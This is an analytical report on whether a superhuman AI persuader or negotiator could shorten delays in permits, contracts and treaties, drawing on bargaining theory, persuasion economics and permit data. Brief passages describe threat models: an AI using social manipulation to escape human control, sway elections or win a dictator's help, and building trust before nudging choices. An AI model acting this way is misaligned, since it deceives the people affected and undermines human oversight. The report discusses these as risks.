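# Whether superhuman persuasion and negotiation could shorten human decision times

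## The question, and the parts of a decision's delay

Decision latency is the calendar time between a request for a human decision and a binding answer. The people who decide on building permits, drug approvals, supply contracts and treaties often spend only a small fraction of that time deciding. For example, a US employer who wants to bring in a temporary foreign worker files a petition called Form I-129. In fiscal year 2018, according to the National Law Review, officers completed 0.64 of these petitions an hour, or about 94 minutes each. In September 2019 the average wait for an answer was 3.7 months. That is about 640 working hours, so an officer was working on the petition for about 0.25% of that time.

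The proportion is much the same for a harder type of case. Foreign investors who seek US residence file a Form I-526, and in 2023 each one took 20.69 hours of what the immigration service calls "touch time", the hours an employee who decides cases spends handling the file. Legal Services Incorporated's *What USCIS’s 2023 Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Reveals About USCIS’s Extensive Delays* (2023) compares that figure with a wait of 58.5 months. Touch time had more than tripled since 2016, but was still only a fifth of one per cent of the working hours in the wait.

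How much of the delay in human decisions could an AI remove if it were far better than any human at persuading and negotiating? The question comes from forecasts about the speed of AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that millions of copies of a powerful model will work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If machines can design a factory or a drug in days, waiting for people to sign off on it may become the slowest step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought vaccines had already reached that point. He remarked in a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that people can design a vaccine in a day and that the rest is "bureaucratic time", which will continue until some AI can "bypass bureaucracy". Persuasion is one proposed way for an AI to do this.

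### Seven parts of the delay

Whether persuasion would help depends on what is happening while people wait. Decision latency divides into seven parts.

| Part | What happens in it | What a better persuader or negotiator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The applicant or the parties write the application, contract or treaty text | Little; any fast writer shortens it |
| Queueing | The file lies untouched behind other files | Win it a better place, at the expense of the others |
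| Evidence gathering | Someone runs tests, surveys, audits or trials | Argue for fewer tests, but not make a test run faster |
| Deliberation | The deciders read, discuss and make up their minds | Shorten it directly |
| Strategic delay | One party waits on purpose, to show strength or to make the other side concede | Find terms that make waiting pointless |
| Meeting calendars | A finished file waits for the next board, committee or session | Obtain a special meeting or a vote by letter |
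| Legally fixed waits | A statute or contract sets a notice, comment or objection period | Nothing for the present file; perhaps a change in the rule for later ones |

In the immigration petitions, the largest part of the delay seems to be the queue. The service sells a faster track, called premium processing, and the Federal Register (2026) lists fees for it of $1,685 to $2,805 from February 2024, with a further rise for inflation in 2026. The fee adds no argument or evidence to the petition. It buys an earlier place in line, which would not be possible if officers spent the ordinary wait thinking about the petition. Border Crossing Law's *I-140 Processing Time (Immigrant Petition for Alien Workers)* (2026) reports that the service currently finishes 80% of petitions for workers with advanced degrees within six and a half months. The wait also depends on the calendar, because the service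 gives priority to petitions for which a monthly State Department bulletin shows an available visa.

Air-pollution permits offer a more direct test, because several American states cut the waiting time without changing anyone's mind about a permit. They used "Lean", a method in which staff map every step of a procedure and remove those that add nothing. EPA's *Lean in Air Permitting Guide* (2013) records the results. Michigan cut the time for major construction permits from 422 days to 98. Iowa cut the time for standard permits from 62 days to 6 by reducing the number of steps from 23 to 7. Idaho reduced hand-offs between staff from 71 to 2 while its permit time fell from 270 days to 97. According to EPA, environmental protection stayed as strict or became stricter.

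EPA chose these success stories to promote the method, and each compares an agency only with its own past. They still show that two-thirds or more of the delay in some offices had nothing to do with disagreement. Times for harder cases fell much less, from 214 days to 180 for Iowa's complex permits and from 164 to 144 for Indiana's modifications of large operating permits. Most of that time remained after streamlining, and it is unclear from the figures how much of it went to evidence, argument or legal requirements.

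### Persuasion as a decisive power

One school of thought holds that social skill is among the few abilities that could let an AI reshape the world. Its best-known text is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wants. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), which paraphrases Bostrom for software engineers, includes rhetorical skill and the modelling of people's psychology in social manipulation.

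Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. From here on, this report uses the more usual meaning of a superhuman persuader or negotiator, which is an AI that changes minds or reaches deals better than the best humans. An AI slightly better than the best trial lawyer would qualify, and so would one that could talk any minister into anything, but they would have very different effects on a permit office. Anyone forecasting the effects of "superhuman persuasion" therefore needs to say how much better than humans the AI is.

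Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did much to popularize the phrase "superhuman persuasion". In October 2023 he wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). He did not say in the post how superhuman persuasion would be measured or when he expected it.

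*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that persuasion in particular matters because, until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, an AI has to get humans to do physical work, such as running power stations and chip factories. It might offer a dictator technological advantages in exchange for help, or sway elections through social media. People have some defences against manipulation by other people, but an AI could discover methods that nobody has prepared for. It might also build someone's trust before it starts to nudge their choices.

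The argument mostly concerns whether an AI could get a yes, not how soon, and building trust gradually takes time. Persuasion does attract heavy spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world spends around ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, and notes that advertisers can improve their methods quickly because they get fast feedback. A ministry that answers one application after eight months gives a learner far less to work with, so AI may become much better at selling products than at obtaining permits.

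Others doubt that such power follows from intelligence. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who pointed out that large increases in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom likens a supercomputer and people to a man and a mouse; Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a closer comparison. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman described a worry that one model, in conversation with the whole world, might accidentally convince everybody of something. The economist Tyler Cowen replied that, after years as a professor, he found people "pretty hard to persuade". Neither Davis nor Cowen offered a measurement, but experiments have since measured shifts in average agreement after a conversation.

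### People and institutions as the limit on speed

On the opposing view, human institutions set the pace and extra intelligence soon stops helping. Amodei's essay is the usual starting point, although it argues for rapid progress overall. Amodei proposes to consider the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists do for labour or capital, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and Amodei's list of factors that can similarly limit the returns to intelligence includes missing data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems and the laws of physics. The list also includes the speed of the outside world, which covers "anything involving communicating with people", and constraints from humans, such as legal requirements on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits and the behaviour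 of governments. Nuclear power and supersonic flight worked as technologies, and Amodei blames regulation and misplaced fears for much of their limited effect.

On this account, a large project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. But Amodei thinks this minimum can shrink over the years, as AI helps to improve the trial system or create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. Legislators would have to agree to those changes, and their decisions take time too.

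The Covid vaccines give a rough sense of how long avoidable delay can last. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, far faster than usual, but Amodei thinks about two would arguably have been enough. If so, about seven months of the delay were avoidable, even though the vaccines worked very well and every government wanted them. Amodei also observes that regulators approve drugs faster when the effect is large, because detecting small effects takes huge trials. Regulators approved the vaccines because of the trial results, which eloquence could not have replaced.

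Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agrees with much of Amodei's essay but considers human imperfections and legal constraints more binding than Amodei does, and so expects slower progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), go further. They accept that AI will be transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of its effects more than the technology does. They use "technological determinism" for the belief that superintelligence will simply obliterate such bottlenecks, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. This is harsh, since the essay itself lists the bottlenecks. More usefully, they argue that naming a bottleneck should begin the analysis. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, we should ask whether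 computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

Despite his 2023 remark, Altman concedes part of this. In the conversation with Cowen, he expected AI to become good at most decisions fairly soon but society to take much longer to grow comfortable with it, because people trust other people more than they trust machines, even when they should not.

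Yudkowsky agrees with Kapoor and colleagues about the present but differs about the remedy. He expects AI to be able to build self-driving cars, but he thinks the cars will stay off the roads unless the AI can also manipulate the minds of bureaucrats. He advises against giving that ability to any system one hopes to keep under control, because he considers human manipulation the most dangerous domain. The disagreement therefore depends on what causes the delay. An official's doubts may respond to argument, and perhaps to manipulation, but a sixty-day comment period lasts sixty days whatever anyone believes, and persuading an official doesn't clear a backlog of four hundred files.

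### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing turns this into arithmetic. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a machine speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. Suppose a process takes time T, and an improvement affects a share p of it and makes that share s times faster. The affected part then takes pT/s, the rest still takes (1 − p)T, and the ratio of the old time to the new is

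speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For a human decision, p is the share of the latency that persuasion or negotiation can affect, and s is how many times faster that share goes with the AI than without it. If an approval takes 12 months and persuasion can affect 40% of that time, an infinitely skilled persuader would cut those 4.8 months to zero. The approval would still take 7.2 months, a speed-up of 1.67 times. Other assumptions give the following results for the same 12 months.

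| Share affected (p) | Twice as fast (s = 2) | Ten times as fast (s = 10) | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4 months | 10.9 months | 10.8 months |
| 40% | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 7.2 months |
| 70% | 7.8 months | 4.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 90% | 6.6 months | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |

If persuasion can affect 40% of the process, making that part infinitely fast instead of ten times as fast saves another two weeks. Halving the time for 70% of the process saves nearly as much as making 40% of it ten times as fast. For the worker petition, the share p is about 0.0025 if persuasion affects only the officer's deliberation, and perfect persuasion would then save 94 minutes out of 3.7 months.

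The formula assumes that the parts happen in sequence and that changing one doesn't affect the others. Real decisions can break these assumptions, so faster persuasion may save less or more time than the formula predicts. If a soil survey and a round of negotiation run side by side and the survey takes longer, a quicker negotiation saves nothing. An application that convinces the reviewer at the first attempt avoids a second submission and a second wait in the queue, so p can be much larger than the hours of deliberation suggest. One applicant with a superhuman advocate may get ahead of others in the queue, but if every applicant has one, the queue is as long as before, or longer if good applications become so easy to produce that more people file them. An AI that decided the applications itself would shorten the queue, but through automation rather than persuasion.

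A persuader might also increase p by getting the rules changed, for instance by convincing a legislature to shorten a comment period. This would benefit later applicants, after a legislative process whose own delay has seven parts.

We still need to estimate p and s for particular kinds of decision. Experiments on AI persuaders and negotiators provide evidence mainly about s, while dated records of permits, company decisions and treaties provide evidence about p. Bargaining theory is relevant to both because it explains why two parties who would gain from signing today may still choose to wait.

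## Bargaining theory: why two rational parties take time to agree

According to Cramton and Tracy's *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (1992), the economist John Hicks concluded in 1932 that most strikes result from faulty negotiation. If Hicks was right, and other slow deals are like strikes, a superhuman negotiator could remove most of the delay just by negotiating competently. Later economists looked for reasons competent negotiators would also wait, starting from a model in which negotiators agree immediately.

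In that model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, a seller and a buyer take turns naming a price for one object. Both know that it is worth S to the seller and a larger amount, B, to the buyer. Each rejection means a wait before the counter-offer, and both parties lose by waiting because a deal is worth less to them the later it comes. The discount rate measures how fast the deal loses value. Suppose a dollar after one such wait is worth δ dollars now, with δ slightly below 1. The party who makes the first offer can work out the least that the other would accept, and offers that. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* shows that they trade at once, and that the first party gets (B − S)/(1 + δ) and the other gets δ(B − S)/(1 + δ). If the object is worth $100 more to the buyer than to the seller and δ is 0.99, the shares are $50.25 and $49.75.

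Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015) recall in *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* that economists admired the model for its single clear prediction, but that the instant agreement it predicted fitted badly with haggling and strikes. Most economists expected that private information, which one party knows and the other cannot check, would easily explain why real bargaining takes time. It does so only under certain conditions, and how much an AI could help depends on those conditions.

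### Private information

A house seller knows the lowest price they would take, and the buyer doesn't. The seller can't prove anything by telling the buyer that the house is worth a lot, because every seller wants the buyer to believe that.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no complete solution. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent and lie in overlapping ranges, so that neither party can be sure a deal is worth making. Suppose also that both are risk-neutral, both may walk away, and no outsider subsidises them. Then no procedure leads to immediate trade in every case where the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

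Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give a short proof. Both parties do best by being honest if each receives the whole gain from the trade: the buyer pays only the seller's cost, and the seller receives the buyer's full value. But the trade creates that gain only once, so someone has to make up the difference. The parties could cover it with an entry fee, but the fee can't exceed what the party with the least to gain expects to win, or that party will stay away. Fees this low never raise enough. For example, if cost and value are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 1/6. A seller with a cost of 1 and a buyer with a value of 0 each expect to gain nothing, so neither would pay any fee.

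The same numbers can be used to calculate how much the parties lose. In a split-the-difference auction, the buyer and seller each write down a price, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, a seller with cost s asks 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b bids 2b/3 + 1/12. They therefore trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. A seller with a cost of 0.4 asks about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48, so they miss a deal worth 0.2.

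A gain of size g occurs with density 1 − g, so the possible gains average ∫g(1 − g)dg from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The auction realizes only gains of at least 1/4, and starting the integral there gives 9/64. This is 27/32 of the possible gains, or 84%. The auction misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but those have the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case.

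The loss can come from late deals instead of missed ones. Ausubel and colleagues point out that the mathematics stays the same if one replaces the probability of trade with e^(−rt), the value of a trade after a delay t at discount rate r. For parties who discount at 1% a week, losing 5/32 of the gains is as bad as delaying every worthwhile deal by 17 weeks.

The theorem's proof covers every kind of conversation, so a better negotiator can't escape the result by talking well. But an AI could change the conditions under which the theorem applies. If it inferred from public records that the seller's cost was certainly below 0.5 and the buyer's value certainly above it, and both sides knew this, they could trade at 0.5 immediately. An AI could also find more counterparties. In a market with m buyers and m sellers, the share of the gains lost to private information falls roughly as 1/m². However,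 the other side would still prefer to hide its limit, and might have its own AI to help.

Commitment might also save time. The auction takes a minute, but it requires the parties to walk away even when their prices show that both would gain from a deal. People tend to try again the next day, and if they expect to, they change their opening prices. An AI agent with a mandate that its owner could not revise might stick to one round. However, not everyone would agree to a single round. Cramton calculates that the 43% of sellers with costs above 0.57 do better in a slower game of offers and waiting than in the auction.

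Private information about quality makes agreement harder than private information about taste does. Suppose a used machine is worth s to its owner, who knows s, and 1.5 times s to a buyer, who knows only that s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Every sale would create value, but at any price p only owners with s below p accept. The average machine on offer is therefore worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to the buyer, who loses money on average. According to Ausubel and colleagues, no voluntary procedure achieves any trade unless the buyer values the machine at least twice as much as the owner does. Checkable evidence of quality would help in a way that more skilful assurances would not.

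### Waiting as a signal of strength

Cramton opens with a 1969 news report about an American and a North Korean general who sat across a table at Panmunjom for four and a half hours without speaking. The American was waiting for the North Korean to propose a recess, but the North Korean eventually walked out.

Silence of this kind can convey information that words can't. A seller who expects to gain $60 from a deal loses $6 when a delay destroys a tenth of its value, while a seller who expects to gain $10 loses only $1. A party with little to gain therefore loses less by waiting than an eager party would lose by imitating it. Anat Admati and Motty Perry built this into a bargaining model in 1987 by letting each side choose how long to wait before answering. Cramton extended the model to cases where both sides have private information.

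In Cramton's solution, neither side makes an offer at first. As time passes, each grows more pessimistic about the possible gain, because a more eager opponent would already have made an offer. Eventually the party with more to gain makes an offer that reveals its valuation. The other either accepts at once or waits again to prove that it needs a better price, then makes a counter-offer that the first party accepts. If a deal is worth making, the parties reach it after at most two offers, and they spend nearly all the time before it waiting.

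The length of the second silence depends on the gains from trade and the parties' discount rate, r. Let G be the total gain the seller would share with a buyer who would only just have accepted the seller's offer, and let g be the smaller total gain with the actual buyer. When the minimum time between offers is very short, the actual buyer has to wait ln(G/g)/r to prove that the gain is only g. If g is half of G, the wait is 14 weeks at a discount rate of 5% a week and 69 weeks at 1%. More patient parties need a longer silence because each week of delay reduces the value of a deal to them by less.

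Faster communication barely affects this. With uniform uncertainty and a discount rate of 10% a year, switching from daily offers to hourly or minute-by-minute offers changes the parties' payoffs by less than 0.1%. Two AI agents bargaining for human owners can exchange a thousand messages in seconds, but the owners still have to lose something by waiting before the wait proves anything. A fixed fee can't replace that loss. Ausubel and colleagues describe a model by Perry in which each round costs a fixed sum rather than a share of the gain, so delay costs every type of party the same. Waiting then proves nothing, and the parties trade in the first round or not at all.

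A weak point of the signalling explanation is its assumption that a party who has gone silent cannot receive a new offer. Once the buyer in Admati and Perry's model commits to a long wait, the seller knows that the buyer's valuation is low, and both would prefer to settle immediately at the price they will eventually agree. But if they could reopen talks, a buyer with a high valuation would commit to the same wait, which would then no longer signal a low valuation. A superhuman negotiator therefore couldn't shorten the silence merely by staying available to talk, but it could if it inferred the other side's valuation some other way, for instance from the prices that the other side's suppliers charge.

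### Faster offers and the Coase conjecture

A different line of theory suggests that fast machines could remove nearly all strategic delay. In 1972 Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its power to charge high prices if it could change them often, because buyers would not pay a high price if they expected a lower one moments later. Economists later proved versions of this "Coase conjecture" for bargaining between one seller and one buyer, where only the buyer knows how much the good is worth to them.

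Suppose a seller with no costs faces a buyer who values the object at $100 with 90% probability and at $50 with 10% probability. The seller would like to hold out for $100. But after enough rejections, the buyer probably values it at $50, and the seller will be tempted to cut the price. A buyer with the higher value foresees this and refuses to pay much more than $50. In Ausubel and colleagues' solution for two possible values, the seller here makes at most four offers, however patient the parties are. Four offers have three intervals between them, so bargaining takes up to three days at one offer a day, or up to three seconds at one offer a second.

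In this model, delay comes only from the slow exchange of offers, so an AI that made and answered offers instantly would eliminate it. But the conjecture fails in several common situations.

One cause of delay is uncertainty about quality. Suppose a company is equally likely to be troubled or sound, and only its owner knows which. A troubled company is worth nothing to the owner and $50 million to a buyer; a sound one is worth $100 million to the owner and $120 million to the buyer. The average value to the buyer is $85 million, less than the $100 million a sound company's owner needs. The buyer makes all the offers. In Raymond Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang's solution, as the time between offers approaches zero, 60% of troubled owners sell at once for $25 million. All the other owners hold out and sell for $100 million after a delay T such that e^(−rT) = 1/4, where r is the discount rate. The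 delay is 28 weeks if r is 5% a week and 139 weeks if it is 1%. If the delay were any shorter, the troubled owners who sell at once would hold out as well.

When both sides have secrets, faster offers can do harm. Ausubel and Deneckere studied a group of equilibria in which the chance of trade approaches zero as the time between offers approaches zero. A seller who reveals a low cost gets almost nothing, since the rest of the bargaining then goes as Coase expected. Such a seller therefore imitates sellers with higher costs, who can distinguish themselves only by delaying for a very long time. In other equilibria, the parties lose no more than Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem requires.

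The conjecture also depends on what the bargainers are allowed to do. Abreu and colleagues study a case in which one party doesn't know how patient the other is, and either may be a stubborn type who never changes a demand. If stubborn types always state their demands at the start, the parties almost always agree nearly at once. The delay becomes substantial if a stubborn party may also postpone its first demand, because a patient bargainer can then show its patience by postponing too. Either party can accept the other's demand at any moment, so the delay does not come from slow replies. A seller can also use reputation to resist Coase's logic. If the buyer's possible gain may be arbitrarily small, the seller can keep prices high and lower them very slowly, because any sudden cut would lead the buyer to expect more cuts.

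### Stubborn postures

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) explains why agreement can take time even when neither party hides how much it values the deal. Two parties are dividing a surplus, and each suspects that the other may be obstinate, meaning that it demands a fixed share and will never accept less. A flexible party can imitate an obstinate one. If both do so, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will give in first.

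Suppose both demand 0.6. A party that concedes gets 0.4 now, and one that wins gets 0.6. At a discount rate of 5% a week, waiting another week costs 5% of 0.4, or 0.02, and brings a chance of winning an extra 0.2. Waiting is therefore just worthwhile if the other side concedes at a rate of 10% a week. In general, party i with demand a_i concedes to party j at the rate

λ_i = r_j(1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1)

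Only flexible parties concede, so the longer a party resists, the more likely it is to be truly obstinate. If this probability starts at z, it reaches 1 at time T = −ln(z)/λ, and no one concedes after that. The table applies these formulas to two parties with equal demands and discount rates.

| Each side demands | Chance of obstinacy (z) | Discount rate per week | Half of contests end within | Last concession by |
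|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5% | 5% | 1.5 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 0.6 | 5% | 5% | 3.5 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 0.6 | 5% | 1% | 17 weeks | 150 weeks |
| 0.6 | 50% | 5% | 3.5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 0.8 | 5% | 5% | 21 weeks | 180 weeks |

A flexible party that holds out can expect no more than it would get by conceding at the start. If both parties demand 0.6 of the surplus, each can expect only 0.4, so delay wastes about a fifth of the surplus. That loss is the same whether the discount rate is 5% or 1%, but at 1% the parties take five times as long to agree.

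Asking for less may be the best way to shorten the contest. If one side raises its demand to 0.7 while the other stays at 0.6, the greedier side concedes more slowly, so it takes longer to build a reputation for obstinacy. To make up for this, it must give in at the start with 53% probability, or 82% if the initial chance of obstinacy is only 0.1%. This is why Abreu and Gul can prove that delay disappears as obstinacy becomes very unlikely, provided the parties can choose from a rich set of demands. Each side's share is then inversely proportional to its discount rate. A superhuman negotiator that could estimate the other side's patience might open with nearly the right demand and avoid a long delay.

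It gains much less from speed. Abreu and Gul also prove that, once the parties have taken their positions, the outcome doesn't depend on the order or timing of offers, as long as both parties can make offers frequently.

The effect of credible commitment depends on whether one side or both have it. An AI with a fixed mandate might be unable to accept less than 0.6. If it could prove this to a flexible opponent, the opponent would concede immediately. But if both sides send such agents with incompatible demands, they never agree. In the row where each side has a 50% chance of being obstinate, the last concession comes within 7 weeks, but there is a 25% chance that both are obstinate and never reach a deal.

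People may take longer to agree than the theory predicts, as they did when Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in a laboratory. An AI that merely bargained as the theory recommends might therefore save some time, even if it couldn't remove the delay that rational parties would choose.

### Optimism and learning

Persuasion has its clearest role when the parties disagree about what will happen if they wait. Suppose two companies each expect to win 70% of a disputed sum when a deadline arrives in ten weeks. At a discount rate of 1% a week, each would want at least 63% to settle today, which no division can give them both. If the deadline were more than 34 weeks away, each would accept less than half today, so they could settle at once. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2011) reviews models in which optimistic parties likewise delay agreement until just before a nearby deadline.

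Over longer periods, optimism alone causes little delay. Yildiz proved that two parties agree immediately if both will remain sufficiently optimistic about their bargaining power for long enough. They may wait, however, if they expect to learn. In the model in *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004), each side overestimates how often it will get to make offers, and experience gradually corrects this, so each can have reason to wait for events to persuade the other. The parties reach agreement on a fixed date, never sooner. That date is the first day if learning is slow enough relative to their impatience, but for any given speed of learning, the delay can be arbitrarily long if the parties are patient enough.

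An AI might persuade the parties sooner. In the ten-week example, the companies could settle today if each lowered its expected share from 70% to 55%. But an advocate for one side has a reason to talk down the other side's prospects, so a neutral adviser that both trusted would probably do better. Some optimism also needs an outside event to correct it. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) models two litigants who disagree about what the judge will decide. The litigants settle as soon as public information about the case arrives, and sometimes earlier. An accurate forecast might partly replace that information if both litigants believed it.

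Faster offers do help in one model, where the value of the deal changes randomly over time. Ortner (2012) finds in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* that optimism can cause wasteful delay in this model, but that the waste disappears when the parties can make offers as often as they like.

### Deadlines

Many negotiations end just before they have to. In laboratory bargaining, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found agreements concentrated near the end of the allotted time. Besides optimism, stubbornness can explain this. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, Fanning (2016) studies parties who pretend to be stubborn without knowing exactly when the deadline will come. They take risks up to the end, and many deals come shortly before the deadline.

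If parties use whatever time they have, the easiest way to get an earlier deal is to set an earlier deadline. This might not make the terms much worse. Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, varied the time pressure in an experiment and found that first proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar across conditions. A superhuman negotiator could propose an earlier date and have the paperwork ready for it. Making the date binding would be harder, because two parties who would both lose by missing a deadline can usually agree to move it.

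### Strikes and holdouts

Wage negotiations provide unusually good data on these theories because the old contract expires on a known date. Cramton and Tracy collected 5,002 American negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Excluding contracts renewed early, only 12% settled before the expiry date. Of those still open, 15% settled on that date, and 24% of the remainder settled the next day. The daily rate then dropped to about 4%, and to 2% within a week.

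Disputes arose in 57% of the negotiations. Strikes occurred in 10%, and the other 47% were "holdouts", in which employees keep working under the old contract while negotiations continue. The median dispute lasted 37 days and the mean was 65, so a minority lasted for months. Strikes normally cost both sides much more per day than holdouts, but they were not much shorter, with a median of 27 days against 32. Unions choose when to strike, so the two groups of disputes may have differed in other ways.

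If private information causes these disputes, greater uncertainty about a company's finances should lead to more of them. Joseph Tracy measured that uncertainty by the volatility of the company's share price, and found more and longer strikes where the price was more volatile. Peter Kuhn and Wulong Gu found in Canadian data that some unions seem to hold out to see what other unions in their industry get. They also found evidence that strikes become rarer when related negotiations have revealed relevant information. These results suggest that a negotiator who is better at inferring private information could prevent some disputes.

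Other evidence fits less well. If a company endures a strike to prove that it can't afford a high wage, longer strikes should end in lower wages. John Kennan and Robert Wilson surveyed the research and consider the relationship ambiguous, according to a summary by Ausubel and colleagues. One American study found that wages fell by 3% for every 100 days of strike, and another found no significant relationship. Kennan and Wilson also report that strikes are more frequent but shorter in good times, and that the rate of settlement tends to decline as a strike goes on.

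The length of strikes is also a problem for the Coase conjecture. American strikes last about 40 days on average, although nothing stops a union from making a new offer every day. Oliver Hart suggested that a strike may cost the company little until its stocks of finished goods run out, so it has little reason to concede before then. An AI could predict when the stocks will run out and might persuade both sides to settle earlier. But the union would still know that waiting costs a company with a full warehouse little.

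In *Final Offer*, a documentary about the 1984 talks between General Motors Canada and the auto workers' union, union leaders discuss whether the company's latest offer is really its last. One of them thinks a month on strike might convince them that it is, but five days could not. General Motors had already said it had no more to give, and the union would have had the same doubt about a more eloquent spokesman. To settle sooner, the company would have needed some other proof that the union could check.

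## Evidence that talk cannot replace

Decision-makers often face the union's problem, because applicants will call a project safe whether or not it is. A careful official waits for evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false, such as a soil sample, audited accounts or a trial result. Economists have worked out how far a persuader can sway an official who reasons this way.

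### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who makes the decision. In the model, when the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a developer knows how many homes a site can take, and a planning officer knows only that any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The officer wants to permit exactly the right number, and the developer wants ten more than that. The officer can't believe an exact figure, because the developer would add ten to it. But the officer can believe a vague statement that the site takes fewer than 30 homes, or more than 30, and will then permit 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A developer whose site takes exactly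 30 homes wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Developers with smaller sites prefer 15 and those with larger sites prefer 65, so none gains by lying. If developers wanted 25 more homes than the officer did, the officer could learn nothing from what they said.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when the parties' interests coincide and is worthless when they are directly opposed. These results don't depend on how eloquent the speaker is. A superhuman negotiator could still help by bringing the interests closer together, for instance by getting the developer to agree to pay for the roads and school places that extra homes would require.

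### Facts that the decider can check

Persuaders can do more with evidence than with talk alone. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which people may withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose sellers of used machines each hold a certificate of quality, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers assume a score of 50, so every seller with a higher score shows theirs. Buyers then assume that the remaining sellers average 25, so those above 25 show theirs too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by showing a certificate.

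Real listeners are less suspicious. In a simple game of this kind, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable facts and hid unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) includes the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. A careful buyer would ask which models the chart leaves out. An AI persuader could exploit buyers who don't ask, although an AI adviser could remind them to.

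If decision-makers are suspicious of gaps in an application, a strong applicant should hand over everything at the start. An AI could compile all the existing evidence on the first day and avoid some official requests for more information, but it could not include measurements that nobody had made yet.

### Bayesian persuasion

A persuader may also influence which measurements people make. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its full result. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of the time.

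The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still does best by convicting when the result is incriminating.

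However, the judge's average belief is still 30%, because it is 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40. With any listener who reasons correctly from known odds, a persuader can change how beliefs spread around the average but can't change the average itself. If the persuader could predict that a conversation would raise the listener's estimate, the listener could predict it too and would raise the estimate beforehand.

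Persuasion has little room when the decider is cautious. If someone starts with a 30% belief and acts only at a belief of t or higher, a persuader can succeed in at most 0.3/t of cases. That limit is 60% for a judge who convicts at 50%, and 31.6% for a regulator who wants 95% certainty, which is hardly more than the 30% that honest and complete evidence would achieve.

The prosecutor's success also depends on the judge knowing that there was only one investigation. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender who can secretly run further experiments and show only some of the results. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many experiments the sender could run, and the sender could gain by selecting results, the sender can no longer do as well as the prosecutor. An AI that can analyse a dataset in ten thousand ways overnight would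 arouse the suspicion that it had selected its results. It could address this by publicly registering its analysis before seeing the data.

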